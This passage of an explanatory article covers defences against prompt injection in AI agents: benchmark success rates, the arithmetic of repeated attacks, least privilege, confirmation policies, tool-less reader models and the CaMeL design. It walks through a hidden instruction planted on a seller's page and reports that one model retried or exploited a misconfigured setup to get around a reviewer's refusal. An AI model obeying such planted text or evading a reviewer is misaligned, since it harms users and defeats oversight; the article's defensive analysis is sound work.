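*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real ones. PromptArmor calls it the only known benchmark to record successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks that tested it. A model can therefore resist every attack in existing benchmarks and still fail a harder one. OpenAI has already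 retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

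The table applies the formula to that rate and to the rates of Astra and GPT-6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra) | 2.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol) | 25.3% | 94.6% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are seldom independent, and the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. It overestimates the attacker's chance of success when some targets are much easier than others. In an extreme case, an attack always succeeds on one task in 100 and never succeeds on the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries 100 times on one randomly chosen task also has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack on a resistant task never works.

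Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same effect in a milder form. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an agent that operated a computer through its screen, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached 79% after eight, so some scenarios were presumably much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

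The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from each failure, as the automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* did. A defender can learn too, for example by blocking a sender after the third suspicious email.

If an attacker sends the same email to 10,000 inboxes and each agent has a 1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect 100 successes, whether or not the results are independent. Correlation between the results changes only how widely the number of successes varies. For example, every agent running one version of a model might obey while none of the others do.

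The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the success rate per attempt. If the attempts were independent, Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% to about 2.1%. By this rough estimate, Astra was 3.5 times as resistant as its predecessor to Gray Swan's attacks, compared with 18 times as resistant to GPT-Red's. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so Astra had probably learned some of GPT-Red's patterns of attack. The smaller improvement is therefore the better guide to how Astra would handle attacks from an unfamiliar source.

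### Least privilege

Software around the model can limit the damage from attacks that succeed. The oldest principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The price monitor needs to open 50 known addresses, edit one spreadsheet and email one person. The retailer can enforce those limits in ordinary code by giving the email tool no recipient field and making the fetch tool reject any address that isn't on the list. A hidden instruction to email the spreadsheet to a seller then fails even if the model follows it.

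The protection doesn't depend on the wording of the attack or on the model, so there is no success rate to measure for a blocked action, although the code that blocks it can contain mistakes. The protection also makes the agent less flexible. If a shop moves a product to a new address, the agent can't follow it until someone updates the list.

Permissions can also change during a task, as they do in Saxton's system once the agent has read a web page. His rule works for a question about bin collections, which needs only an answer, but it would make the price monitor useless, because the agent has to read a page before it has any price to record.

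### User confirmation

Asking the user before an important action lets them catch what the model missed. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The tests covered all kinds of unintended actions, including those not caused by an injection.

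| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped the weaker model a lot, especially with payments. It added little to Astra's overall result and had no measurable effect on data leaks. The policy relies on the model to judge when it applies, so an injection that makes the model treat a payment as routine may also stop it from asking.

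Software that requires confirmation avoids this problem. In March 2026, OpenAI described a check in ChatGPT that asks users to confirm before certain data leaves the conversation (Lang, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*). But confirmation depends on the user's attention. The retailer could approve one email each morning, but would soon stop reading the requests if the agent asked about all 50 spreadsheet entries, and nobody is there to answer when a job runs overnight.

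A second model can do some of the checking. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the Auto-review feature judges certain commands that would run outside the agent's restricted environment and blocks those it considers unsafe. The agent must then accept the decision. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases, it exploited a gap in a badly configured setup. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. No attacker was directing these agents, so a reviewer needs to be secure even when the model it reviews is usually cooperative.

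### A reader model without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that has the tools and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An attacker who takes over the second model through an injection can't use it to send an email or make a payment.

The protection depends on what the reader model returns to the planning model. If the planning model reads a free-text summary, the summary can carry an injection. Claude Code's web fetch tool has this weakness. If the reader model can return only a number, a date or one item from a fixed list, there is no room for a command. The planning model can also handle a longer text without reading it, by telling other software to put "the result of step 3" into a document.

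Some tasks don't divide this way. An agent that debugs a program or negotiates by email has to read the output or replies and reason about them, so a reader that can return only a number doesn't help.

### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, extends the two-model idea. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a planning model that reads only the user's request and writes a complete program to carry it out. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this record against a set of rules before every tool call.

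Suppose the retailer's price monitor worked this way, and a seller's product page contained a hidden instruction to buy a licence from the seller's site. The seller had also hidden a false price of £30 on the page, for a product that costs £40.

1. The retailer asks for a price check and supplies the 50 addresses. The planning model writes a program that opens each page, gets the price, records it and emails the retailer if it has fallen by more than 10%.
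2. The interpreter opens the seller's page and passes the text to the reader model, which has no tools and must return a number.
3. The reader sees the instruction to buy a licence. Even if it wants to obey, it can't call a payment tool, and a number can't add a step to the program.
4. The reader also sees the false price and returns 30. The interpreter records that this number came from the seller's page.
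5. The program writes 30 in the spreadsheet. The rules allow this, since the spreadsheet is meant to hold prices from web pages.
6. The program compares 30 with yesterday's 40, finds a fall of 25% and emails the retailer at the address the retailer supplied.

CaMeL controls where a value can go and what it can do, but it cannot check whether the value is true. A hidden instruction to make a payment fails because the program was set before anyone opened the page and included no payment. A false price on the page still reaches the retailer, even though every step works correctly.

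Whether a false price leads to an unauthorised payment also depends on the plan. If the retailer had asked the agent to reorder stock automatically whenever a price fell below £35, the false price would have triggered a purchase. The rules could require approval for any payment that depends on a number from a web page, but then reordering would no longer be automatic. A simpler safeguard is to check any price that has changed by more than, say, 20% since the day before. This would have caught the false price, but it would also flag some genuine sales.

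CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, with a guarantee that injections could not break its security rules. An agent without the defence completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, and somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. The loss of seven percentage points is fairly small, but benchmark tasks may be easier to plan in advance than many real ones. An agent can't plan how to "do whatever the client's email asks" without reading the email, or how to follow an online installation guide without reading the guide.

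### Whether training can make the risk manageable

One argument that training will make the risk manageable is that attackers' success rates have fallen quickly. In the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded less than a third as often against Astra as against its predecessor, and well under half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in its own software, and The Decoder suggested that it might have solved the problem for browsers. People already use email and payment cards even though the defences against spam and fraud are imperfect.

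David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks even well-trained language models may always be prone to mistaking data for commands, a mistake that parameterised queries prevent in databases. He therefore recommends that developers plan for this flaw by limiting what a fooled model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

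The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. OpenAI, which has put much effort into training, acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. According to Lang, OpenAI now compares the problem to social engineering, in which a fraudster talks an employee into breaking the rules. Companies train staff to recognise such tricks, but also require a second signature on large payments. The comparison supports both training models and limiting what they can do.

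There is still no agreement on how low the success rate of attacks must be before a developer can drop the restrictions. The comparison with spam works best when failures are small, scattered and easy to reverse. It works less well for an agent that can empty a bank account or publish a customer database, because one successful attack may be enough, and an attacker with access to the same product can practise until something works. For such agents, David C's advice seems right even at Astra's or Opus 5's success rates, because no developer can test a model against attacks that nobody has written yet.

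Restrictions work less well when the task requires freedom to act. A coding agent that can't run unfamiliar commands, or an assistant that can't act on an email, loses most of its value, and many users will grant the permission. For those agents, the model's own resistance is often the only defence left, so a fall from 27.0% to 8.5% matters a great deal to the people who use them.
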